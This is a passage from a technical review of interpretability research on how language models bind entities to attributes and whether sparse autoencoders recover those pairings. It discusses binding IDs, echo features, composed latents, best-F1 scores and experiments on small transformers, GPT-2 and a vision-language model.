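Here N is a bell curve centred on p, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights depend on the group indicated, and the width σ depends on p. On a scale where 1 means the formula's probabilities are identical to the model's, the formula scored about 0.95 for the small Gemma model. A formula that always chose group p scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by spreading the probability evenly over all groups.

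The simpler formula also assumes that positional information is exact, so part of that gap is unrelated to lexical or reflexive retrieval. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. But the other two terms clearly contribute. Removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, and removing the lexical term lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last.

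### Cells for entities and relations

A single ID per person isn't enough if the text gives several facts about each. In "Alice was born in Rome and lives in Paris. Bob was born in Oslo and lives in London", both Oslo and London belong to Bob, so his ID alone doesn't distinguish where he was born from where he lives. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models assign each fact a cell, which combines an entity index and a relation index. London's cell is (2, 2), because Bob is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation. The cell is the address used to find the fact, and "London" is the payload returned.

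To look for cells, they generated texts that each described three entities through four relations, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as short stories. They collected the activations at the attributes from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They then fitted a partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in the activations that best predict the two indices. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

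The fit was almost as good when the experimenters renumbered the indices 1, 3, 9, 27, so the activations seem to preserve the order of the cells rather than particular numbers. Most of the grid also remained intact when they shuffled the order of later entities' attributes but kept the original indices. A regression trained on the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit.

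A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the cells. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should predict which answer an intervention will change, not just that accuracy will fall. Dai and colleagues did both kinds of test. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question was "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer "Berlin", the model has to infer the relation from "Perm" and take the person from "Jose", and it can't just copy what followed a matching phrase.

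In the first experiment, they moved the activation at an attribute such as "Berlin" to different points on the grid. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was inside Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the cell's centre. In another, they shifted the relation index of the example answer, "Perm", by one step. This lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the same person's attribute under the next relation. Shifting the entity index at the name in the question, or either index at the last token, also had the predicted effect. In a further test, disturbing the cell directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect. The shifts are better evidence than this test because the new answer could be predicted from them.

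The evidence that different topics share one system of cells is weaker. Directions learned from texts about one topic, such as cities, often predicted the indices poorly for another, such as jobs. The fit improved once the experimenters added the average difference between the two topics' activations. But they calculated this difference separately for each cell, so the correction requires knowing the indices the regression is supposed to predict. The texts were also artificial. Dai and colleagues could identify the signal in a dataset of real documents when the passages resembled their training examples.

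### Information that depends on the rest of the text

In all these accounts, the model can store the fact that Bob lives in London without a feature that means "Bob lives in London". A latent for "second pair" could be active at "London" in this text and at "Paris" in a text that mentions Alice second. "Second pair" would be an accurate description of the latent, but the reader would also need to find a matching latent at "Bob" to connect it to him. Cells don't identify entities on their own either. The relation index is a partial exception, since Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings had similar positions on the grid.

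Lexical and reflexive information is more than a number, but it also works only in combination with another position. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a name or a pointer that had no match in the text, the model used the order of the groups instead.

Feature analysis should be easiest with lexical storage or direct binding, where the activation at "London" contains something about Bob himself. Even then, a latent for "Bob" might not be enough. The activation could also contain "Alice" just because the text mentioned her before "London", and the code would have to distinguish the person who lives in London from someone who was only mentioned earlier.

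## What dictionary learning returns for each way of storing pairs

The latents that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how the model combines an entity with its attribute. Wattenberg and Viégas worked out the consequences for several possible schemes. Suppose the model has m concepts, each with its own unit vector, and x and y are each a sum of a few of these vectors. The model has to store the pair (x, y) in one activation.

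### Echo features

A plain sum x + y doesn't show which concept belongs to which side of the pair. A simple way to preserve this is to multiply one side by a fixed matrix A before adding:

r = x + Ay

If A is a random rotation, it maps each concept's vector to a direction nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. "Paris" is represented by v_Paris on the left side of the pair and by Av_Paris on the right, and the inner product of r with either vector shows whether Paris is on the corresponding side.

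In Wattenberg and Viégas's idealised case, x and y are independent, and each concept is present on each side with probability 1/m. The activation r is a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular vectors, which is the kind of data dictionary learning handles well. It would return v₁, …, vₘ and also their duplicates Av₁, …, Avₘ, which are the echo features. With 10,000 concepts, the dictionary would have 20,000 entries, and nothing in it would show that the entries for v_Paris and Av_Paris concern the same city. A list of three items would give three copies of each concept. A binary tree that uses one matrix for left branches and another for right branches would give a copy for every path, so a concept could have eight copies at depth three alone.

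Attention does something similar, because each head multiplies whatever it copies by its value and output matrices. The match isn't exact, since a single head's matrices have low rank and may not rotate vectors far. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) derives that the residual stream in a simplified transformer after two attention steps is a sum of eight vectors, one for each of four tokens and one for each of their positions. One token's vector is unchanged, and the other three have passed through the first head's matrices, the second head's, or both. The same word could therefore have four different directions, depending on how it reached that position.

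Autoencoders find latents that look like duplicates. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a 2024 report of many "induction features", which correspond to predicted next tokens. They propose a more direct test, which is to look for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their suspected echoes. No one seems to have published such a test since. It would also need a control, because in a space with n dimensions there is always a matrix that maps a given set of n linearly independent vectors onto any n targets. A good fit would be convincing only if the matrix also worked for pairs left out of the fitting, or if it came from the weights of an attention head.

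### Two facts at the same position

Even if an autoencoder finds all the echo features, they only show which role each concept has. Suppose one activation contains the sum of both facts from the Alice and Bob text:

(v_Alice + Av_Paris) + (v_Bob + Av_London) = (v_Alice + Av_London) + (v_Bob + Av_Paris)

A perfect dictionary would describe both versions of the text as "entity Alice, entity Bob, city Paris, city London". Marking roles distinguishes a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck because the two animals have different roles, but it doesn't help here because Alice and Bob have the same role. The same cancellation happens whenever each fact is a vector that depends only on the entity plus a vector that depends only on the attribute, however the model computes those vectors.

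To avoid this, the model could use different matrices for each fact:

r = B₁x₁ + A₁y₁ + B₂x₂ + A₂y₂

The code could then contain "first entity Alice" and "first city Paris", which a reader can match. But the number of copies of each concept grows with the number of facts. Five facts and 10,000 concepts would require 100,000 dictionary entries. The strengths of the features could also carry the pairing, for example if Alice and Paris were both twice as strong as Bob and London. If each fact has its own position, the pairing is unambiguous as long as the reader keeps the positions separate.

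### Predicting a behaviour and steering it

Researchers often also use a probe's direction as a steering vector, adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas call it a predict/control discrepancy when the best direction for predicting isn't the best one for steering, and they suggest that echo features could cause this.

In their example, a layer adds a copy of the previous token's activation, rotated by A, to the current one. If v stands for toxic content, then after this layer v means that the current token is toxic, and Av means that the previous one was. Researchers who train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which may be a harmless function word, could find Av. But the next word's toxicity might depend mostly on v, changing by 0.9 for each unit of v and by 0.1 for each unit of Av. Subtracting Av would then have only a ninth of the effect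 of subtracting v. The best steering vector would be a weighted sum of both, and researchers would have to experiment on the model to find the weights.

The discrepancy is real, but it can arise without echoes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions, starting with the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. The other directions corrected increasingly for variation among texts of the same class. For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

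In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts.

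Sadeghi and Becker attribute the discrepancy to variation within each class. Suppose true statements have a higher value in one entry of the activation, but the topic of the text also shifts this entry, and shifts a second entry by the same amount. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the effect of the topic. Used as a steering vector, the same direction has half its squared length in the second entry, which has nothing to do with truth. A simple prediction, which assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour, correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases. Echo features might be one source of correlated variation, but the experiment gives no particular reason to think so.

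The discrepancy can also affect sparse autoencoder latents. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A linear probe separated the two kinds of entity perfectly. One latent was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but multiplying its value by up to 50 didn't make the model refuse to answer more often. By contrast, a single direction both predicted and controlled whether the model wrapped JSON output in code fences.

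Galeone and colleagues also built two nearly perpendicular directions that each separated real from invented entities almost perfectly. Echo features would produce this pattern, but so would any other redundant information. Another explanation, which Wattenberg and Viégas also mention, is that some features represent the input and others the upcoming output. "This name is unfamiliar" and "refuse to answer" are different concepts, so their directions need not be two copies of one.

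### Products of features

A model could also store pairs by multiplication. The outer product xyᵀ is a table of every entry of x times every entry of y. It has n² numbers, so the model would need some linear map π to compress it to n:

r = π(xyᵀ)

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of concept i in x and concept j in y, then π(xyᵀ) equals the sum of aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ) over all i and j. Every ordered pair of concepts has its own vector, so it is generally still possible to recover which concepts were paired, even when the model adds several facts together.

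The drawback is that the dictionary would need up to 100 million entries for 10,000 concepts, compared with 20,000 for the additive scheme. One hundred million is about three times the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. Many pairs would also be too rare to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for dictionary learning to find, but "inspiring architecture" might not be. They use the term "dark matter" for information in the activations that such methods can't find.

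Bricken and colleagues found some evidence of specialised entries like these. They found no single latent for English prepositions, but they found one for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. This doesn't show that the model multiplies features, because an autoencoder can create such entries even if the model doesn't. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, the evidence on whether trained networks use such products is mixed, with mostly negative results for CLIP and some positive ones for recurrent networks. If a model does use them, the catalogue should factor into two much shorter lists, and a decoder with polynomial terms, as in *PolySAE* (2026), can cover pairs of features without a separate entry for each.

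### Dark matter

Binding IDs could be dark matter for a different reason. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the IDs in any given text could be effectively random, because binding only requires different pairs to have different IDs. No particular direction would then recur often enough for an autoencoder to learn it.

Suppose each ID is a random unit vector in a ten-dimensional subspace. An autoencoder could reconstruct it with 20 latents, two for each axis, one per direction. None of these latents would mean anything on its own. Ten of them would be active at a time, with values adding up to about 2.6 on average, whereas a feature with its own dictionary entry needs only one latent with a value of 1. So training might well leave the IDs in the error term.

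The experiments on language models suggest that IDs are more regular than this. If IDs had been random in each text, the average difference that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap them would have been close to zero, and adding it wouldn't have changed the model's answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) likewise reports that models reserve a specific low-rank subspace for the order of important tokens. So a dictionary may well contain stable latents for "first pair" and "second pair", but they would be easy to overlook because the passages that activate them most strongly may not share a topic.

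Some codes would hide even the individual concepts. If x and y are lists of zeros and ones, the model could bind them with the exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 where the lists differ and 0 where they agree. It would first rearrange the entries of y so that binding x to y differs from binding y to x. If each entry of y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each entry of the result is too, regardless of x. A linear readout could not then detect x, although x could be recovered exactly from the result and y. Work cited by Wattenberg and Viégas suggests that neural networks compute exclusive-ors of sparse features, but whether they use them for binding is an open question.

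### Composed latents

An autoencoder may also combine concepts that the model stores separately into a single latent, called a composed latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular unit vectors, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly, with values that add up to 2. A single latent with the unit vector (v_blue + v_square)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of latent values, is therefore 29% lower for the composed latent. The composed latent also has an advantage in a TopK autoencoder, because it takes up one of the k places instead of two.

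Anders, Neo and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). Each example in their data had one feature from each of two pairs, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. A tiny network compressed the examples to two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned the four diagonal directions, each of which combines a colour and a shape. Changing the learning rate or the size of the penalty didn't reliably make them learn the individual colours and shapes instead.

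The autoencoders learned the combinations more cleanly when the strengths of the colour and the shape varied independently, even though a single composed latent can't match two different strengths. The penalty can explain this too. If the strengths are a and b, the penalty is a + b for the original directions, while a dictionary of diagonals can reconstruct the activation using two latents with a penalty of √2 times the larger strength. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the original directions and about 0.94 for the diagonals.

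This changes if many examples contain only one feature. When 75% do, the average loss is about 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. Anders and colleagues tried this mixture and found the original features more often, but still not consistently. The autoencoders may therefore sometimes learn combinations even when the original features would give a lower loss.

Using only two colours and two shapes also unusually favours composed latents, because there are as many combinations as features. With 100 of each, every combination would be a hundred times rarer than its colour or shape. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the original features in such cases, unless particular combinations are very common, but they didn't test this.

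### Evidence from language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for composed latents in GPT-2 Small. They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the dictionary vectors of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents instead of on the model's activations. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to describe each vector. A latent for Albert Einstein combined meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

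These descriptions accounted for 55% of the variance of the dictionary vectors. Given the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of a similar size, and replacing them with those latents only slightly worsened the reconstruction.

The experiment shows that many dictionary vectors are roughly sums of simpler ones. It doesn't show that the sparsity penalty caused this in every case, because the model itself might have a single feature for Einstein that points in a similar direction to "scientist" and "German". But Leask and colleagues found latents in larger autoencoders that each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as one would expect if the larger autoencoder had combined them.

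In theory, composed latents should be limited to small dictionaries or very common combinations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until they want to describe a tree by itself, which takes something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Peng et al. prove that if activations are sparse sums of basic features, a well-trained dictionary of limited size approximately recovers the most common ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that the number of active latents is suitable and that any two features sometimes occur apart.

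One test of the theory used autoencoders of many sizes, trained on two models that turn texts into single vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with around 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. This suggests that combinations don't simply replace simpler latents as dictionaries grow. The larger dictionaries could still contain many composed latents as well, and activations inside a language model may behave differently from text embeddings.

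In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that the codes of language models don't combine as neatly as a list of basic features would. In artificial data, the latents for two features together were close to the combined list of latents for each feature alone. In real models, putting a compatible adjective before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switched off some of the latents active at the noun alone. This could be a sign of composed latents, but the model might also suppress some of the noun's features when an adjective comes first.

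### Composed latents as a record of pairings

A code that contains "blue square" and "red circle" is reliable evidence of which color goes with which shape only if the activation itself contains the pairing. If each composed latent's vector is just the rescaled sum of its parts, a scene with a blue square and a red circle gets the same code as one with a blue circle and a red square. If that code contains "blue square" and "red circle", it is wrong about the second scene, and a reader can't tell from the code which scene produced it. Separate latents for colors and shapes also leave the pairing unknown, but they don't imply a false one.

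A composed latent is reliable if its position holds only one pair, or if the model represents the combination with something beyond the sum of its parts, as CLIP must do in its object vectors. For GPT-2, the 45% of variance that Leask and colleagues' meta-autoencoder missed might include this extra information, or four meta-latents might just be too few to describe a vector accurately.

This distinction also matters for attempts to remove composed latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a method that trains an autoencoder and a meta-autoencoder together, and penalises the first for dictionary vectors that the second can easily reconstruct. The penalty would be large for a "blue square" latent that is merely a sum and smaller for one with a substantial component of its own, so in principle the method could remove the misleading composed latents and leave the informative ones.

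Even informative composed latents can cover only pairs that are common in the autoencoder's training data. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 autoencoders on 300 million tokens. If every token contained one of 100 million equally common pairs, each pair would appear about three times. Real pairs are far less evenly distributed, so some, such as Einstein and physics, would be frequent enough to get their own latents, but most would be too rare.

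Pairs that a prompt introduces for the first time, such as a fictional Alice and her city, wouldn't appear in the training data, so the autoencoder would have to describe them with separate latents or with a composed latent for a similar pair. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail at compositional generalisation (handling new combinations of familiar concepts). Composed latents are therefore least likely to help with the facts that binding experiments test, which a model can only learn from the prompt.

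## Tests of whether a sparse autoencoder keeps the pairing

A researcher can check a sparse autoencoder for a pairing in several ways, and one check can succeed where another fails.

The replacement test replaces the activation x with the reconstruction x′ and runs the rest of the model. If the model still answers correctly, the reconstruction contains the pairing in a form the model can use. The probe test trains a classifier to read the pairing from the code z. The single-latent test checks whether any one latent is active when Alice lives in Paris and inactive otherwise.

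If the reconstruction contains the pairing, the code must contain it too, because the decoder computes x′ from z alone. A linear probe with weights w, applied to the reconstruction, computes

w·x′ = w·(Dz + c) = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c

The output of a linear probe on the reconstruction is a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant, so a linear probe on the code can recover anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can.

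A code can pass both of these tests and still have no single latent for the property. Suppose one latent is active for Alice and Bob, another for Bob and Carol, another for Carol and Dan, and another for Dan and Alice. Any two latents active for the same person together identify that person, but no latent does so alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe a dictionary like this, in which latents cover small, overlapping sets of names. Their own autoencoders resembled this arrangement more than any other they considered.

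The replacement test shows whether the pairing is lost in the error term, and the single-latent test shows whether someone reading the list of latents would notice the pairing. The share of variance that the reconstruction explains is a poor substitute for either test, since the pairing may account for only a tiny part of the variance.

### Best-F1

The usual score for the single-latent test combines two numbers. Precision is the share of a latent's active positions at which the property is present. Recall is the share of positions with the property at which the latent is active. The F1 score is

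F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Best-F1 for a property is the highest F1 score of any latent in the dictionary. Researchers usually average it over a group of properties, such as all the names in a dataset. In the example with overlapping latents, if the four names are equally common, each of Alice's latents has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so the best-F1 for her name is 0.67.

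Makelov and colleagues discuss some weaknesses of the score. It ignores how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is always slightly active but has high values only for Alice gets a low score. This matters if the strength of the activation carries information, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*. The score is also too high for very common properties. If a property is present half the time, a latent that is always active scores 0.67.

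Some researchers instead count a feature as recovered if some dictionary vector points in almost the same direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that a feature can pass this check even if its matching latent is never active when the feature is present. This was true of 9% of the features that passed in a well-trained autoencoder, and up to 77% in a deliberately degraded one. F1 avoids this mistake because it depends on when a latent is active, but it doesn't show that the latent affects the model's output.

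### A small model that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a workshop paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies these tests to a model whose binding method the researchers could work out completely. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, gives more details.

The model is a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Its prompts contain five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, an attribute and a comma. A question then names a relation and an entity, and the model has to return the attribute. In words, a prompt might be "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob works-in London, … lives-in Alice?" The question reverses the order of entity and relation so that the model can't just match the same two tokens in a row and copy the next one. After training on 16 million artificial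 prompts, the model answered every test question correctly.

Before the first layer, a linear probe at the comma identified the attribute in only 1.13% of cases, about chance for 100 possible attributes. After that layer, probes identified the attribute every time from one head's output and never from the other's. Probes on the other head's output identified the entity and the relation, also with 100% accuracy. The first layer therefore collects each fact at its comma, with one head writing the address (the entity and relation) and the other writing the payload (the attribute).

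To find out how the address combines its two parts, the researchers averaged the address head's output for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation. They then tried to predict these averages with a sum:

address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u_entity + v_relation

Here μ is the overall average, and each entity and each relation has one vector of its own. The sum accounted for 99.8% of the variance among the 1,000 averages. Even for the worst-fitting combination, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.992, where 1 means the same direction.

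The second layer compares the question with these addresses. In every test prompt, the query at the question mark had a higher inner product with the key at the correct comma than with the key at any other comma, in both of the layer's heads. The inner product for the correct comma exceeded the highest one for a wrong comma by more than 100 on average.

Patching confirmed that the address determines which fact the model retrieves. The researchers copied an address that matched the question onto the comma of a different fact, leaving that fact's payload in place. Two facts then matched the question, and the model did not clearly favour either answer. When they also corrupted the address of the original fact, the model switched to the other fact's attribute. The gap between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, went from 24.46 in favour of the original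 answer to 24.49 in favour of the new one.

### What the autoencoders recovered

The researchers trained one autoencoder on the output of the address head and another on the residual stream after the first layer, where the address and payload are added. Each had 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average. They explained about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively.

According to *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, the model kept its full accuracy when it had to work with reconstructions. Even a small drop could have hidden a large loss of information about the pairing. The 1,000 combinations are probably 100 entities times 10 relations. If each prompt draws its facts at random from these, the entity in the question usually appears in only one fact, so a model that ignored the relation would still be right about 97% of the time.

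The probes in *Investigating Relational Composition* read the activations rather than the codes. However, the replacement test already provides most of the information that a probe on the code would. Apart from any normalisation, the second layer's keys are a linear function of the reconstruction, which is a linear function of the code. So when the correct fact gets the highest score for a given question, the second layer has in effect acted as a linear probe and identified the right address from the code.

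The single-latent test gave a very different result. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the score that an ideal dictionary with one perfect latent for every entity, relation and payload would get.

| Where | Property | Best-F1 | Ideal separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 0.585 | 1 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 | 1 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 | 1 |
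| Residual stream | Entity and relation together | 0.195 | 0.18 |

A perfect dictionary would also score about 0.195, so the low score does not show that the autoencoder failed, even though a linear probe on the same activations identified the combination every time. If the address is the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, the shortest accurate description has one latent for Alice and one for "lives in", and none for the two together. Alice's latent is then active at every fact about Alice. If there are 10 equally common relations, this latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1 for the combination of Alice and "lives in", which gives an F1 score of 0.18.

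The linear probe's success doesn't imply a joint feature either. If one probe scores all the entities correctly and another scores all the relations correctly, adding their scores gives the right combination the highest total, which is enough for perfect accuracy on 1,000 combinations.

A dictionary with one latent per combination would reverse the pattern. It would score 1 for combinations and only 0.18 for entities, because each latent would cover a tenth of the facts about Alice. The autoencoder at the address head had 1,024 latents, just enough for this solution, but training didn't produce it.

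The separate scores are better evidence that something went wrong. An entity score of 0.585 could mean that each entity's best latent is active only for that entity but in just 41% of its appearances, or that the latent is active in all of them but also for other entities. In either case, someone reading the list of active latents would have trouble telling which entity the fact is about. The model doesn't need superposition here, since its residual stream has 256 dimensions and only about 210 entities, relations and payloads to represent.

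Part of the reason may be the number of active latents. Two latents are enough to describe an address, but the autoencoder could use about eight, and a TopK-style loss doesn't penalise the extra ones. It can use them to split an entity into several overlapping pieces if that slightly improves the reconstruction. Retraining the autoencoders with two or three active latents would be a simple check. Autoencoders also split features for other reasons. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how a latent for a general concept, such as mathematics, splits into latents for algebra and geometry as the dictionary grows. An entity's latent could split by relation in the same way.

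### One fact at each position

The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the binding problem. Each comma holds one fact, so the model never has to add two facts in the same activation. With ideal latents, the code at the first comma would be "Alice, lives in, Paris", which is unambiguous. The low scores show that an autoencoder can describe the parts of an address badly, but not that it can describe all the parts well and still lose the connection between them.

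*Investigating Relational Composition* rightly calls the result a small example of Wattenberg and Viégas's concern about dark matter, not a full demonstration of it.

Pretrained models sometimes store information about several entities at one position. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that they represent the traits of the current entity and those of the previous one in two largely perpendicular "slots". "The current person is tall" and "the previous person is tall" therefore have different directions. A dictionary for such a model would need both directions, and a test would have to check that the dictionary doesn't confuse them.

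### Names and their order in GPT-2

There is little evidence of this kind on binding in pretrained models. In the closest detailed study, Makelov and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The model has to connect names with roles in this task, although it isn't quite the Alice and Bob problem. Earlier research had found that the model detects which name is repeated and whether that name came first or second. Attention heads in later layers then avoid the repeated name and copy the other one. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

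They first built a reference dictionary using these labels. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately the overall average plus three vectors, one per attribute. They also tried a dictionary with a separate vector for each combination of name and order, such as "the single name is Mary and it comes first". The change made almost no difference to the reconstructions. For most types of attention head, the simpler dictionary accounted for at least 95% of the variance in the more complex one's reconstructions.

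Name and order therefore combine in GPT-2 much as entity and relation do in the small model. Feng and Steinhardt likewise found that models add binding IDs to the content of an activation. If models generally store this information as sums, a low score for joint latents is expected, and researchers should look for latents for the individual parts.

Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the queries of one attention head in GPT-2's later layers, using 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty. These queries contain all three attributes at once, and both names affect the model's output. In the best case, 85% of the single names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5, compared with 10% of the repeated names.

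This difference implies that most of the latents were specific to Mary's role as the single name. A latent that was active whenever Mary appeared in the sentence would score 0.67 both for "the single name is Mary" and for "the repeated name is Mary", assuming she is equally likely to have either role, so such latents would have raised both percentages. The autoencoder therefore recorded the pairing of names with the single role, but mostly left out their pairing with the repeated role.

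The missing half had slightly shorter vectors. As the researchers shrank the vectors for the single names, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated names. The researchers saw a similar effect in artificial data. So a feature's size relative to others in the same activation can determine whether it gets a latent. If the payload vectors in the small fact-retrieval model are longer than the address vectors, this could also explain why its autoencoder recovered payloads so much better than addresses.

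The order of the names has only two possible values, so two latents would be enough, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more. Each latent was active for a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped and had no recognisable meaning. If ten latents divide one of the values equally, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, for an F1 score of 0.18. A latent that is always active would have a higher F1 score, 0.67.

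Autoencoders trained from different random starting points, or on different data, split the order in ways that were more similar than chance, so overfitting alone doesn't explain this. Makelov and colleagues showed in a simplified model that a dictionary with many arbitrary pieces can have a lower loss than one with the two obvious latents, even with unlimited data. This is worrying for binding because order is one of the main things language models use to keep track of pairs, and a researcher could look through all ten latents without realising that together they represent "first".

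The researchers tested whether they could use each autoencoder to change one attribute without affecting the others. They removed one latent from an activation, added another, and checked whether the model's prediction changed as it would have if they had edited the sentence. Standard autoencoders with a sparsity penalty did much worse than the reference dictionary, but TopK autoencoders with three active latents, one for each attribute, were competitive with it. The TopK autoencoders did best when the researchers chose whichever latents worked for a particular edit, rather than the ones with the highest F1 scores. A dictionary can therefore be useful for controlling a model even if its latents don't match the labels a person would choose.

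### What the error term contains

Makelov and colleagues also tested what the reconstruction leaves out. They first ran the replacement test on groups of attention heads, and measured the gap between the logits of the two names, which is normally about 3.3. They then did the reverse, replacing each activation with the average activation plus the error term:

x → average + (x − x′)

If the error term contains nothing relevant to the task, this should reduce the model's performance as much as using the average alone. If its output still favors the right name by more than it does with the average alone, the error term must contain some of the information relevant to the task.

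Autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type did well on both tests, but those trained on ordinary web text did not. Their reconstructions were worse substitutes for the activations, and their error terms retained some of the information needed to choose between the names. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text matter most in practice, because researchers who search a model for unexpected features don't know in advance which sentences to train on.

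The autoencoders for web text were small by current standards, with 8,192 latents, and in some of them up to 90% of the latents were almost never active. Better autoencoders might leave less information in the error term. The test also treats the error term as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the missing information was about the names, their order or something else.

The same paper includes a smaller test with TopK autoencoders trained on the full training text of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. The stories mention a child who loves an animal and a sport, and end with "really loved both". Changing up to eight latents at the word "both" had less effect than a single swap of vectors from the reference dictionary, which changed the animal. Again, a dictionary trained on general text didn't isolate the information, although this task has only one entity and so can't involve confusing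 one with another.

### A spatial relation in a vision-language model

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar gap in a larger model. The study examined why vision-language models wrongly detect danger on building sites. It used 355 pairs of images. In each pair, the same worker stood close to an excavator in one image and at a safe distance in the other. Both images contain the same objects, so a list of objects can't distinguish them.

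Zhou scored different signals in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL by the probability that a random image with a given property gets a higher value than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Single latents reached 0.857 for the presence of a worker and 0.826 for an excavator. The best single latent for whether the worker was near or far reached only 0.548, even though a linear probe on the activations reached 0.82.

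Zhou concludes that the relation is spread over many units rather than carried by one identifiable feature. That is plausible, but the autoencoders explained only 80% to 84% of the variance, so the relation could also be in the error term. A probe on the code would help separate these explanations. If it did about as well as the probe on the activations, the information would be in the code but spread over several latents. If it did much worse, the autoencoder would have lost the information. The probe on the activations succeeded on these edited images but did hardly better than chance on ordinary photographs of building sites, so it may have learned something narrower than distance.

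### A direct test for binding IDs

The capitals task of Feng and Steinhardt would make a more direct test, because the model's accuracy on it falls to chance when both pairs have the same ID. If a reconstruction preserves the names and countries but drops the IDs, the model should still name one of the two capitals but choose between them at random. If the reconstruction damages the names and countries as well, the model should also produce cities unrelated to the text.

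Running the model on the average activation plus the error term would then show whether the error term contains the missing IDs. The average has to come from texts with the same structure but different people and countries, with each pairing equally common, so that it doesn't favour either answer. The names and countries may need to come from the reconstruction, since the model can't retrieve a capital without them. If adding back only the part of the error term in the binding subspace restored the right answers, that would be good evidence that the autoencoder had left the pairing in the error term.

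## Pairings carried by how strongly a feature is active

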